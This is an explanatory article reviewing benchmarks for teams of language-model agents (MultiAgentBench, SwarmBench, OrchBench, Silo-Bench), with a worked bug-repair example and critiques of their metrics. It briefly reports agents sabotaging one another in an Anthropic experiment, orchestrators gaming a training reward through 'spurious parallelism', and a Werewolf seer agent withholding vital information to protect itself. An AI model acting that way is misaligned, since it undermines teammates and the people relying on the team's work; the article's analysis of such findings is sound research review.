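# How benchmarks for teams of language-model agents measure organisation and long-run cooperation

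## Teams of language-model agents and how they can be organised

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly observes its situation, chooses an action and sees the result, until it finishes its task or runs out of budget. Most of its actions are tool calls, in which the model writes a function's name and arguments, ordinary software runs the function, and the output is added to the model's context (the text it reads next). A team is several agents working on one task, using the same underlying model or different ones. Developers build teams mainly because agents can work in parallel and each can keep a shorter, cleaner context. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark for teams should measure whether the agents divided the work sensibly and kept cooperating over a long job, which the usual scores cannot do.

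### Three agents repair a program

Suppose a user opens the settings window of a web application, picks the dark theme, presses Save and reloads the page, but the theme is light again. The setting isn't saved because the browser sends a field called `theme`, while the server looks for `colour_theme`.

OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's coding product Codex, describes a team for almost exactly this job. One agent, which we call Debugger, reproduces the fault in a browser. Mapper traces the code responsible, and Fixer makes the smallest fix. An orchestrator, here a fourth agent, splits the task, hands out the parts and gathers the results.

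Each agent has a role, which consists of its share of the work and its permissions. Software enforces some parts of a role, and the rest depends on the agent following its instructions. In OpenAI's version, Mapper runs in read-only mode, so it cannot edit files. Debugger can edit files but is instructed not to change the application code.

A round is one cycle in which each active agent may observe, communicate and act. In this example, each agent can make at most one tool call per round, and the repair takes six calls. The table shows two runs by the team. In the second run, Fixer also has the browser tools and does not wait for the other agents.

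| Round | Divided run | One-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debugger reproduces the failure; Mapper searches for the code that saves settings | Fixer reproduces the failure |
| 2 | Debugger inspects the browser's request and reports `theme`; Mapper opens the server code and reports `colour_theme` | Fixer inspects the request |
| 3 | Fixer renames the field | Fixer searches for the code |
| 4 | Debugger saves and reloads; the theme stays dark | Fixer opens the server code |
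| 5 | | Fixer renames the field |
| 6 | | Fixer saves and reloads; the theme stays dark |

In the divided run, the reports go to the orchestrator, which passes them to Fixer. A team's topology is the pattern of who can communicate with whom. This team's topology is a star with the orchestrator at the centre. If every agent could write to every other, it would be a full mesh. Chains and trees are also common.

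A single agent could plausibly do all the work in a run. In the kind of team that OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide describes, every agent has the same tools, so only the instructions prevent this.

### What the final answer hides

A benchmark that grades the final answer gives both runs full marks, since the same line has changed and the same check passes. A single-step test, which shows the model a situation and checks whether its next action is right, also scores the two runs the same, because both consist of the same six correct calls. The runs differ in who made each call, in which round, and whether one agent's report changed what another agent did. In the divided run, Debugger made three calls, Mapper two and Fixer one, while in the other run Fixer made all six and its teammates contributed nothing.

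In *SwarmBench*, a benchmark for orchestrators, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) complain that evaluations of teams mainly measure the quality of the final answer. They want scores for how the orchestrator splits the task, creates subagents (agents that another agent starts) and combines their results. Such scores are process metrics, which measure how a team worked rather than whether it succeeded.

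Process metrics can also mislead. For example, the number of active agents is poor evidence of teamwork. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes two failures that Moonshot had to prevent when it trained a model to direct subagents. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator falls back on working as a single agent. Moonshot countered this by rewarding the model for creating subagents, but such a reward can lead to "spurious parallelism", in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the work meaningfully. Moonshot therefore also rewarded the share of subtasks that subagents finished, and it gradually reduced both rewards to zero during training.

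Moonshot's measure of time is harder to inflate. It splits a run into stages and counts

$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ the number that subagent $i$ takes. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts, because the others finish while it is still working.

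Counted this way, the divided run of the repair takes (1+2)+(1+1)+(1+1) = 7 steps. The orchestrator takes one step to start Debugger and Mapper, which work in parallel for two steps each. It takes another to start Fixer, which needs one, and another to send Debugger back for a one-step check. The one-agent run also takes 7 steps, one for the hand-over and six for Fixer's work. The orchestrator's two extra steps in the divided run cancel the two saved by parallel work, so the team gains nothing on a bug this small. If Debugger's and Mapper's investigations took ten steps each instead of two, the divided run would take 15 steps and the one-agent run 23.

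Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which swarms of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. All the games were bad, but the repository records show differences in how the models worked together that scores for the games alone would have missed. With 80 agents, teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and closed few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. The later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because the typical agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got its changes merged.

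Anthropic interprets the Opus 4.8 pattern as hardly working together at all, which seems a little harsh. Anthropic's own *Run agents in parallel* advises users to partition the work so that each teammate owns a different set of files. Agents that keep to separate files may be dividing the work sensibly or failing to work as a team, and a measure of file sharing cannot distinguish the two.

### Three questions about a team's design

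A designer can choose a team's members and their roles before the run begins, as in the repair, or an orchestrator can choose them during the run. In Gao and colleagues' description, the orchestrator gives each new subagent a configuration $\phi_i=(r_i,m_i,\tau_i,c_i)$, which consists of a role description, an underlying model, a set of tools, and a local context or subtask prompt. Self-organisation goes a step further by letting the agents themselves decide who takes part, who does what and who talks to whom. Products are only partly self-organised. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents a feature in which a lead agent writes a task list, and a teammate that has finished one task can claim the next whose prerequisites are complete.

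An agent's role can also be temporary. In the research system *ArcticSwarm* (2026), the surrounding software changes an agent's prompt, tools and access at every assignment, and an agent that has finished its task becomes a reviewer when it is next idle. In such a system, a benchmark that adds up scores agent by agent will mix several roles together.

Teams differ in who sees the whole state, meaning everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In a centralised team, one agent with a global view makes the decisions, while in a decentralised team each agent decides from its own local view. Many real teams fall in between because the orchestrator sees reports rather than the things they describe. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that details often get lost when an orchestrator relays findings through several handoffs. If the orchestrator in the repair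 summarised two reports as "a naming mismatch", Fixer would have to look up the names again. Some designs have no coordinator. In the handoff pattern, which *SemaClaw* (2026) describes, the agent in control names a better-suited agent and hands over control along with some shared variables.

Tasks differ in how many dependent rounds of work they take. Fixer's edit depends on both reports, and Debugger's last check depends on the edit. A long-horizon task has many such rounds, so early choices constrain later ones. The total number of steps is a poor measure of this. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* help page advertises up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps, but those steps run in parallel, and an even split would give each subagent about 13.

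OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before, and Anthropic gives similar advice for sequential tasks, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies. This advice is sound for users, but it means that ordinary use of these companies' products gives little evidence about how teams of agents cooperate over many dependent rounds.

### The formal model

The standard model in planning research for a team whose members have only local views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Several agents act at once in a world that none of them fully observes. Each chooses its actions based on its own history, and all share one reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman,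 2013) defines the Dec-POMDP as a generalisation of the POMDP, which is the case with a single agent.

Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2026), in *DecArena*, write the model for language-model agents as the tuple $(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{S},\{\mathcal{U}_i\},T,R,\{\mathcal{O}_i\},O)$, and then add a graph that limits which agents can talk. The repair fits it like this:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the repair |
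|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{A}$ | the agents | Debugger, Mapper, Fixer |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | the possible states | contents of every file, the running application, the stored settings, undelivered messages |
| $\mathcal{U}_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$ | click, search, open a file, edit, send a message, wait |
| $T(s' \mid s,\mathbf{u})$ | the probability of the next state $s'$, given the state and everyone's actions $\mathbf{u}$ | what an edit does to the program |
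| $R(s,\mathbf{u})$ | the shared reward | 1 when the final check shows that the theme survives a reload, otherwise 0, for all three alike |
| $\mathcal{O}_i$ | what agent $i$ can observe | the browser for Debugger, source files for Mapper, messages for each |
| $O$ | the probability of each observation after a transition | a page may load from an out-of-date cache |

Agent $i$ draws its action from a local policy, $u_{i,t}\sim\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_{i,t})$, where the history $h_{i,t}$ is the agent's own sequence of observations and actions up to time $t$. For a language-model agent, the history is roughly its context, and the policy is the model together with its prompt. The goal is to find local policies that together maximise the expected total reward.

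*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) stresses that agents in the standard model cannot explicitly share information. To include Debugger's report, the modeller has to treat sending it as an action by Debugger and receiving it as part of Fixer's next observation. The orchestrator can be modelled as a fourth agent whose observations are the reports. If it received every observation immediately and chose every action, the model would reduce to a single-agent POMDP.

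Planning is harder when each agent sees only part of the situation. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents and a finite horizon, finding the best joint policy is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof uses a game in which two agents each privately see one position on a huge grid and name a tile to put there. They lose a point if the two tiles could not belong to the same legal tiling. Since neither agent knows what the other saw, they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their policies already agree on a legal tiling of the entire grid. This result concerns optimal planning in the worst case, so we can't use it to predict how well a team will handle an ordinary bug.

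A Dec-POMDP fixes the set of agents in advance, while an orchestrator may create them as it works. It also assumes that all the agents share one reward, so it does not describe another of Anthropic's experiments, in which three agents had orders to move the same program, each into a different language, and sabotaged one another.

### How products use teams

Most current products have a lead agent that starts subagents and collects their results. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these tools, found that coding agents widely supported this pattern by March 2026. In OpenAI's version for its GPT-5.6 models, the lead has six coordination actions: start a subagent, message an agent, give it more work, wait, interrupt it, and list the agents. Anthropic's Claude Code offers subagents, experimental teams with a shared task list, and workflows in which a script holds the plan and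 acts as the orchestrator. In November, Sugue (2026) reported that Perplexity had launched Teammates for its Max users. These are ongoing agents whose roles the user assigns.

Roles have become less rigid. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) described how Anthropic's Claude Research relied on prompts that specified the roles and number of agents, and predicted that models would learn to make these choices themselves. Moonshot's method trains models to do this. According to the same article, Claude Research used 3.75 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent, so a team may outperform one agent partly because it uses more tokens.

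### A teammate as a tool, and as a peer

The lead-and-subagents pattern works partly because the lead agent can use other agents as tools. *AOrchestra* (2026) formalises this as an action, `Delegate(Φ)`, where Φ bundles an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. A new agent carries out the subtask and returns the result to the orchestrator as an observation. The orchestrator sends a request, waits and reads the reply, just as it would when calling a search engine.

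A peer agent keeps acting while the others work. If Fixer is already rewriting the settings form while Debugger tests it, Debugger's report may be out of date by the time it arrives. Each agent therefore has to keep track of what the other is doing, what it has promised and what it has not yet heard. Anthropic reports that current agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tool calls, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

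This matters more when agents depend on each other's work. Anthropic also set 45 agents to search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a shared forum and peer review. The swarm, running on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. Much of that gap comes from where they searched. About half of the swarm's finds lay outside the directories assigned to the separate agents, and inside those directories the two methods used about as many tokens per flaw. The swarm still kept working as a group, partly because an agent that misses a flaw does not disrupt the others' searches. In the fantasy game, agents built on each other's code, and the share of changes that were merged fell as teams grew from 10 agents to 80, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

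## What existing benchmarks score, and what they fix in advance

The designer of a benchmark for teams must decide how much of the organising to leave to the agents. If the designer picks the roles, decides who may talk to whom and ends the run after one exchange, the agents have almost nothing left to organise. *Tool-RoCo* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2025), which introduced a benchmark for teams of simulated robots, argues that earlier benchmarks do roughly this. It criticises earlier work for concentrating on "single-step tasks and centralized orchestration" and ignoring how teams are organised and how they cooperate over many turns, a criticism that is about half right.

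### How far the charge holds

Zhang and colleagues criticise benchmarks including LLM-Coordination (2023), which tests models in cooperative games, and MultiAgentBench (2025). They separately discuss tests in which agents must coordinate to reach a shared goal, such as RoCo (2024), where language models control robot arms, and Collab-Overcooked (2025), which uses a cooking game. They object that most systems in this second group use a predefined communication protocol or a fixed pattern of active agents, which means the tests reveal little about how agents would organise themselves.

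"Single-step" is the weakest part of the criticism. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) allows up to 20 rounds for building a structure in the video game Minecraft, while an episode of Tool-RoCo lasts at most ten turns. Tool-RoCo also borrows its three tasks from RoCo, so tasks of this length already existed. "Centralised orchestration" is also wrong for MultiAgentBench's main results, which come from agents in a mesh with no central planner.

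The complaint about central control fits two benchmarks from 2026 better. SwarmBench (Gao and colleagues) tests one model as the orchestrator of a team. OrchBench (Ren, He and colleagues) tests one model as a planner and simulates the rest of the team.

| Benchmark | Rounds | Who sets the roles | Who controls communication | What counts towards the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiAgentBench, by Zhu and colleagues, March 2025 | Up to 5 in research and 20 in Minecraft; whole games in Werewolf | The designer | The designer, through a graph of permitted links | Task result, milestones reached, a judge's rating of coordination |
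| Tool-RoCo, by Zhang and colleagues, November 2025 | Up to 10 | The designer, through each task | The designer, except that agents in some settings activate and release teammates | Valid tool calls, task success, share of calls that activate or release teammates |
| OrchBench, by Ren and colleagues, July 2026 | None; the planner writes one plan | The planner | The planner, which lists every transfer of information | Simulated quality, time and tokens |
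| SwarmBench, by Gao and colleagues, August 2026 | As many as the orchestrator uses within its budget | The orchestrator | The orchestrator, to which subagents report | Accuracy, time saved, cost, a judge's rating of the process |

In MultiAgentBench, OrchBench and SwarmBench, an ordinary team member cannot recruit a teammate or open a new line of communication. Either the designer fixes the team's members and communication channels in advance, or one model in charge of the team chooses them.

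### Most benchmarks report only whether the task succeeded

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey by an independent researcher who had no part in Tool-RoCo, audited benchmarks on a different point. The audit concerns what they report, and it uses four dimensions:

- E1 is task success or accuracy.
- E2 is parallelism efficiency. It covers how much faster the team is than one agent working through the job serially, and what share of the agents' work is relevant to the task.
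- E3 is collaboration quality, such as how often messages repeat one another, whether a debate reaches a resolution and how varied its arguments are.
- E4 is protocol overhead. It covers the tokens spent on delegating work, how far one bad message spreads through the team, and security problems such as malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent.

Zhang calls a benchmark native to multi-agent systems if it reports at least three of the four. Most of the audited benchmarks report only E1.

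To see why this is a problem, suppose that an agent solves a task 30% of the time and that a program can recognise a correct answer. Five agents working independently, without exchanging messages, will succeed 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. On E1 this looks like a large gain from teamwork, but it comes entirely from the extra attempts. Measures of E2 and E3 would show that the agents duplicated one another's work and didn't communicate.

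Many of the benchmarks that report only E1, such as SWE-bench for repairing software and WebArena for using websites, were designed for single agents, so the audit mainly shows that researchers test teams on single-agent benchmarks. It lists only three benchmarks aimed at multi-agent systems. MultiAgentBench reports E1 and, depending on the task, parts of E2 and E3. TAMAS covers only the safety part of E4, and Moonshot's internal Kimi Swarm Bench is closed to outsiders. The audit's counts come from 84 works, 18 of them benchmarks, that Zhang selected up to 4 May 2026, so the counts do not estimate shares of the whole field.

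SwarmBench, released three months later, reports accuracy, time saved, a rating of the process and the cost of each run, so it appears to pass the three-out-of-four test.

None of the four dimensions records who organised the team, so a benchmark could report all of them even if the designer had set every role and message route. Zhang recommends running the same task under several topologies to show how much of a method's gain comes from its preferred team structure. This would be a useful comparison of the designer's choices, but it wouldn't test whether agents can make those choices themselves.

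### Inside MultiAgentBench

MultiAgentBench is the most detailed open benchmark in the audit that was built for teams. It has four scenarios in which agents share a goal and two in which their goals conflict. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. None was among the strongest models even in March 2025, so the scores are little guide to what agents can do in December 2026, but they are still useful for understanding the measures.

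| Scenario | What the agents do | Basis of the task score | Best task score | That model's coordination score, and its rank among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Write a research proposal that answers five set questions | A judge's ratings for innovation, safety and feasibility | 84.13, GPT-4o mini | 52.00, fourth |
| Minecraft | Build a structure from a full description | Share of blocks with the right type, place and orientation | 33.60, GPT-4o mini | 61.50, fourth |
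| Database | Find out why a database is slow | Share of cases in which one of two guesses is right | 53.00, Llama 3.1 70B | 37.70, fifth |
| Coding | Write a program to a specification | Ratings of the code | 65.10, GPT-4o mini | 66.30, fifth |
| Bargaining | Negotiate over a product, with two buyers and two sellers | A judge's ratings of strategy, progress and interaction | 74.47, GPT-4o mini | 74.20, first |
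| Werewolf | Play villagers who must find the hidden werewolves | Average of daily goals met and games won | 36.33, Llama 3.3 70B | 76.30, first |

In every scenario the designer provides the roles and a graph. Each edge connects two agents and specifies their relationship, such as "collaborates" or "supervises", and agents can communicate only along these edges. In the research scenario each agent has a profile based on a real scientist's publications, and all the agents can talk to each other. The database team has exactly five agents, and a planner assigns each of them one possible cause to investigate. In Werewolf the players have secret roles set by the rules, and the game software relays every message in a set order.

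The research runs stop after at most 5 rounds. For Minecraft the stated limit is 20, though the appendix also describes runs as stopping after the tenth turn. One transcript covers 20 rounds, so the higher limit applied at least some of the time. But a high limit doesn't guarantee long cooperation. The agents in that transcript exchanged messages in the early rounds, mostly repeating each other's sentences about where to find sandstone, and sent none in the last 15.

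The benchmark doesn't give the chance baseline needed to interpret its database scores. Each case has one true cause out of five, and the agents may name two, so picking at random would succeed 40% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B (34.0) and Llama 3.3 70B (28.5) scored below that level, and two other models scored 45. Only Llama 3.1 70B, at 53.0, scored clearly above it, and even this lead is modest on a test set of 50 cases. These scores are weak grounds for conclusions about how well five agents share evidence.

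Werewolf is the best counterexample to the claim that benchmarks use single-step tasks. A full game lasts several nights and days, and a secret that a player keeps on the first night can decide the last vote. With GPT-4o always playing the werewolves, Llama 3.3 70B won 35% of its full games as the villagers, and GPT-4o won 25%.

### The milestone score and team size

To measure progress along the way, Zhu and colleagues divide each task into milestones. A language model reads the record of the run, decides which milestones the team has reached and lists the agents that contributed to each. The key performance indicator, or KPI, is then

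$$\mathrm{KPI}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $M$ the number of milestones and $n_j$ the number of milestones to which agent $j$ contributed. It is the average, over all agents, of the share of milestones that each one helped to reach.

If a team reaches all 10 milestones in a task and the judge credits exactly one agent for each, the $n_j$ add up to 10 however the work was shared, and the KPI is 10/(10N) = 1/N. The same perfect result therefore scores 0.50 with two agents, 0.20 with five and 0.14 with seven. More generally, if a team reaches a fraction $f$ of the milestones and the judge credits an average of $c$ agents for each milestone reached, the KPI is $fc/N$.

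This affects an experiment on team size, in which Zhu and colleagues ran the research scenario with 1, 3, 5 and 7 agents on 20 papers. They found that the KPI fell as teams grew, and attributed the fall to more complex collaboration. But in this scenario the judge is told to list only the top two or three contributors to a milestone, so a team that reaches every milestone can score at most 1 with three agents, 0.60 with five and 0.43 with seven. At least part of the fall therefore comes from how the KPI is calculated. The average task score rose gradually when the team grew from one agent to three, which also suggests that a lower KPI need not mean worse work.

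Another flaw in the formula is that averaging the individual values of $n_j$ discards the information about who did what. Suppose the three-agent repair from the previous section has four milestones: reproduce the fault, find the server's field name, rename the field and confirm the fix. In the divided run, Debugger earns two of them, Mapper one and Fixer one, so the KPI is 4/(3×4) = 0.33. In the run where Fixer does everything, Fixer earns four and the others none, so the individual values differ but the KPI is again 0.33. A team can also raise its KPI by having several agents take part in each milestone, whether or not the extra help was needed.

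### The coordination score

MultiAgentBench also has a coordination score, based on two ratings from a language model acting as judge. The judge rates communication from 1 to 5 for clarity, use of results, and fit with the agents' profiles and relationships. It rates planning on the same scale for clear assignments, defined roles and a sensible division of the workload. The coordination score is the average of the two ratings, multiplied by 20 in the published results.

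The best-known oddity in those results is Llama 3.1 70B in Minecraft, which had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75.00, but a task score of 0.21, so its teams placed almost no blocks correctly. Zhu and colleagues traced the failure to the model's tool calls. Fewer than half of them could run, compared with almost all of those from the two GPT models and around 80% from the other two Llama models.

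The judge's instructions for the coordination score don't separate how well agents plan together from how well they operate their tools. A score that did would be valuable, because agents may plan well and still fail because they can't operate their tools. Under the instructions, the judge rates whether agents used task results effectively and whether their planning led to successful progress. A team that builds nothing should do badly on both, so a rating of 3.75 out of 5 suggests that the judge gave more weight to how the conversation read than to what the agents achieved.

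Across the benchmark, a high score on either task performance or coordination often accompanies a low score on the other. In the database and coding scenarios, the model with the best task score had the worst coordination score, and in Minecraft the model with the worst task score had the best coordination score. The paper still calls coordination a good indicator of task performance, on the grounds that one model leads on both scores in three scenarios. Its own figures show this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf.

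Human ratings provide limited support for the judge's scores. Six annotators rated 60 Werewolf runs using the same instructions as the judge, with two annotators per run, and their averages were mostly close to the judge's. The text reports a largest gap in communication of 0.38 points, but GPT-4o mini received 3.61 from the annotators and 3.00 from the judge, a gap of 0.61. The judge gave GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B the same communication score, while the annotators scored GPT-4o mini a full point higher than Llama. The other five scenarios, including Minecraft, had no such comparison.

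Communication scores zero when agents send no messages, and a lone agent has no teammate to write to. This rule may therefore explain part of the large rise in the coordination score from one agent to three in the team-size experiment.

### Which team structures did best

Zhu and colleagues compared a star, a tree, a mesh and a chain in the research scenario. The tree adds a layer of planners below the top one, and in the chain each agent passes its decision to the next.

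The mesh did best overall and used tokens most efficiently, though the star's task scores were similar. The tree did worst, with high token use and the lowest scores for both the task and coordination. This is plausible for a small team writing a short proposal, since a layer of middle managers mostly adds messages. It is much weaker evidence about jobs with many dependent parts, where relaying information through a hierarchy might justify the extra messages. The proposal scores also come from a judge, and a single agent can write a proposal without information that only a teammate has.

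A further comparison covered different ways for the planner in a star to make its plans. Coordination was best when the planner recorded what it expected from each task and later compared this with what happened. Letting the agents discuss the plan as a group did worst on every measure. The authors suggest this was because the planning group was too large.

They also varied the limit on rounds, using GPT-4o mini and ten Minecraft tasks. Both scores rose as the limit went from 1 to 7, then dropped sharply at 10. At 20, the task score partly recovered. The paper suggests that long interactions may degrade coordination, through overhead or conflicting instructions. If so, the task score should have kept falling at 20. With only ten tasks, chance is at least as good an explanation for the dip.

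All these experiments compare structures that the researchers imposed. They can help a designer choose between a star and a mesh, but the agents never had to notice that their structure was unsuitable or try to change it.

### SwarmBench: choosing and directing helpers

SwarmBench gives that decision to a model. Gao and colleagues assembled 400 samples, 50 for each of eight tasks, and grouped the tasks by the part of the orchestrator's job they stress most. Hard mathematics problems, batches of files to download and questions about long sets of documents test how the orchestrator splits up work. Reviewing papers, diagnosing software failures and a treasure hunt test how it delegates. Writing long surveys and filling in tables from web searches test how it combines results.

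The orchestrator chooses a model for each subagent from a pool of six, using short descriptions of what each model is good at. It cannot call the task's tools or answer by itself, and the framework hides part of the task from it. These restrictions stop a strong orchestrator from doing all the work, but they also mean the benchmark can't reward a model for recognising that a job, like the small repair, is not worth sharing.

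The treasure hunt is the clearest example of what delegation involves. The orchestrator stays at a base on a mostly hidden 9×9 map and creates two kinds of agent. Scouts move quickly, collect keys and open chests, while carriers move slowly and bring opened chests back. A chest scores only when a carrier delivers it to the base, so poor timing or a poor mix of roles lowers the score. GPT-5.4 had the best result but delivered only about 10% of the available value.

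GPT-5.4 was also the best orchestrator overall, with an average of 50.49 and the top score on six of the eight tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed with 43.51. A language model again rated process quality, and combining results was consistently the weakest skill. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with a human's, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.80.

For time, Gao and colleagues report

$$\text{Parallelism gain}=\frac{T_{\text{model}}+T_{\text{tool}}}{T_{\text{wall}}}$$

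where the numerator adds up the time taken by every model call and tool call, and $T_{\text{wall}}$ is the time that actually passed. If two subagents each work for ten minutes at once, the gain is about 2. It is also about 2 if both carry out the same search, although one of them could have produced the result just as quickly. Moonshot's count of critical steps, which the previous section described, doesn't reward duplicated work in this way. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain, but neither figure shows how much of the work was necessary.

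It is harder to tell whether the team itself helps, because only Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested both alone and as an orchestrator. Its average rose from 23.76 alone to 33.05 with a team, though it did better alone at downloading files and diagnosing failures. On four tasks, Gao and colleagues also gave the lone agent as much money to spend as the team, and the team still won three. This controls well for cost, but not for the team's access to five other models.

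Another comparison suggests that access to several models matters a lot. On the web-search task, GPT-5 mini alone scored 6.32, voting among six models with no division of labour scored 26.66, and a team led by GPT-5.4 scored 38.67. Voting therefore achieved well over half of the team's improvement over GPT-5 mini without any orchestration. Some of the remainder may reflect GPT-5.4's own ability, since it was not tested alone. AOrchestra, which runs its subagents one after another, scored 38.55 with GPT-5.4 in charge, so parallel work made almost no difference to accuracy on this task, though it may have saved time.

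An older benchmark is also called SwarmBench. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm Intelligence* (Ruan et al., 2025) uses it to test decentralised groups in which each agent sees only its surroundings and no orchestrator gives orders. The two benchmarks test nearly opposite forms of organisation, so readers need the year to interpret a "SwarmBench score".

### OrchBench: scoring the plan without running it

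OrchBench tests planning without real helpers, because when a real team fails, it can be hard to tell whether the plan was bad or a helper carried out a good plan badly. Ren and colleagues turn real problems, such as financial questions and database queries, into graphs of 10 to 1,000 subtasks. An arrow from one subtask to another means that the second needs the output of the first. The graph is fixed, so the planner doesn't decide how to divide a problem into subtasks. It assigns each subtask to an agent, and when an arrow connects subtasks assigned to different agents, it states how much of the output to pass on.

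A program then works through the plan by fixed rules. A subtask starts as soon as its agent is free and every subtask it depends on has finished. The program also tracks how much information survives. If the plan omits a transfer that a subtask needs, the program halves the quality of that input. The quality of the subtask's result is the geometric mean of its inputs' qualities, reduced further if the agent has had to compress its context.

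In the repair, Fixer needs reports from Debugger and Mapper. If both arrive intact, the fix has a quality of 1. If the planner forgets to send Mapper's report, the quality drops to √(1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.71, which also lowers the quality of the final check. A real Fixer might notice that the server's field name was missing and look it up in an extra step. The simulated Fixer can't, so OrchBench probably overstates the damage from a missing message when agents can recover the information themselves.

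The final score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1: the quality of the final results, time efficiency compared with the shortest possible schedule, and token efficiency compared with a single agent. Across nine models, omitted transfers became the main difficulty as the graphs grew. With 10 subtasks, each model omitted fewer than one transfer on average. With 100, the averages ranged from 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 22.7 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini. Claude Opus 4.8 included 98% of the required transfers in its plans at 500 subtasks but only 44% at 1,000, while Gemini still included all of them.

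Adding agents helped only up to a point. Raising the maximum number of agents from 16 to 64 more than doubled the number that planners used but left the scores nearly unchanged. The size of each agent's context mattered more. When an agent could hold 16,000 tokens, a team's quality was 0.302 higher than a single agent's, and at 128,000 tokens the advantage was 0.007. In the simulator, teams help mainly because a single agent runs out of context. That follows partly from the simulator's rules, which reduce quality when an agent compresses its context and give no credit for other benefits of a team, such as a second opinion.

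Ren and colleagues compared the simulator's scores with the quality of work by real teams in Claude Code on MultiAgentBench tasks, and found a correlation of 0.816. This figure is based on six models, and without Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini it falls to 0.421, which could easily be chance. Simulated time and token use make up two thirds of the overall score, but they correlated negatively with the real figures, at −0.264 and −0.607. Ren and colleagues respond that real time and token use depend on the framework, and that simulating them under controlled conditions still allows a fair comparison of planners. That is reasonable, but the overall score is a poor predictor of how much time and how many tokens a plan will use in a real run.

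An experiment on 20 MultiAgentBench tasks was more encouraging. The researchers used the simulator to choose one handoff to add to each plan, changed nothing else, and ran the plans with real agents. The average score rose from 3.754 to 4.150 out of 5. This supports using the simulator to find gaps in a plan, but it doesn't show that the simulator's choice of handoff was better than an arbitrary one.

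### From orchestrators to peers

In both 2026 benchmarks, one model directs helpers that carry out its instructions and return results. A high score is evidence that the directing model can assign work and route information. In SwarmBench, it is also evidence that the model can split a task and combine the results. A high score on either benchmark gives almost no evidence about how the model would behave as one of several equals.

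A peer has to judge for itself what its teammates need to know. Without an orchestrator in the repair, Mapper would have to realise that the name `colour_theme` matters to Fixer, and Fixer would have to wait for it or ask. In SwarmBench the orchestrator handles this. In OrchBench the plan lists the transfer, and the simulated agents always deliver and use what the plan specifies. Silo-Bench comes closer to testing whether agents can judge what their teammates need, because it spreads information across agents and tests whether they can combine it.

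GPT-4o lost one of the Werewolf games in MultiAgentBench while playing the villagers, including the seer, who can check one player's identity each night, and the witch, who has a single antidote. On the first night the seer learned that a player called Lucy was a werewolf. It told nobody because, according to its recorded reasoning, speaking up would make it a target. The werewolves attacked the seer anyway, and the witch decided to save the antidote for a more important moment.

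## Showing that a task needs a team

In the Werewolf game that GPT-4o lost, only the seer could know that Lucy was a werewolf, so the other villagers depended on the seer to tell them. Most jobs that people give to agents don't create this kind of dependence. One agent could do the whole small repair alone, for example, so a team's success at it is weak evidence of cooperation.

A benchmark can make cooperation necessary by dividing up the information, the permissions or the available time, so that no agent can finish the job alone. To show that this has worked, its designers need to compare the team with:

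- a single member that has only its own share, which should fail
- one agent that has everything, whose score shows how hard the task is when nobody has to communicate
- independent agents with the same total budget, whose best result shows what extra attempts achieve without communication.

Few benchmarks report all three, and the choice of baseline often decides whether the team appears to win.

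### Silo-Bench splits one problem among many agents

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, test teams in information silos, where each agent holds only part of the information. Their simplest task is to find a global maximum. A program draws random integers, cuts them into equal lists (shards), gives one shard to each agent and records the largest number overall. Suppose five agents receive three numbers each:

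| Agent | Its numbers | Its own maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 47, 5 | 47 |
| 1 | 88, 3, 41 | 88 |
| 2 | 60, 19, 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 34, 91, 8 | 91 |
| 4 | 27, 55, 66 | 66 |

The answer is 91. Agent 3 holds it but can't know it is the largest. An efficient team needs three rounds and eight messages. Four agents send their maxima to Agent 0, which compares them with its own and sends 91 back. Then all five agents submit it.

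The agents have no assigned roles, although some prompts include hints about method, such as a question about whether the agents can identify a leader. All agents act at once in each round, and messages arrive in the next round. An agent that submits an answer can no longer send or receive messages. The run ends when every agent has submitted an answer or after 100 rounds.

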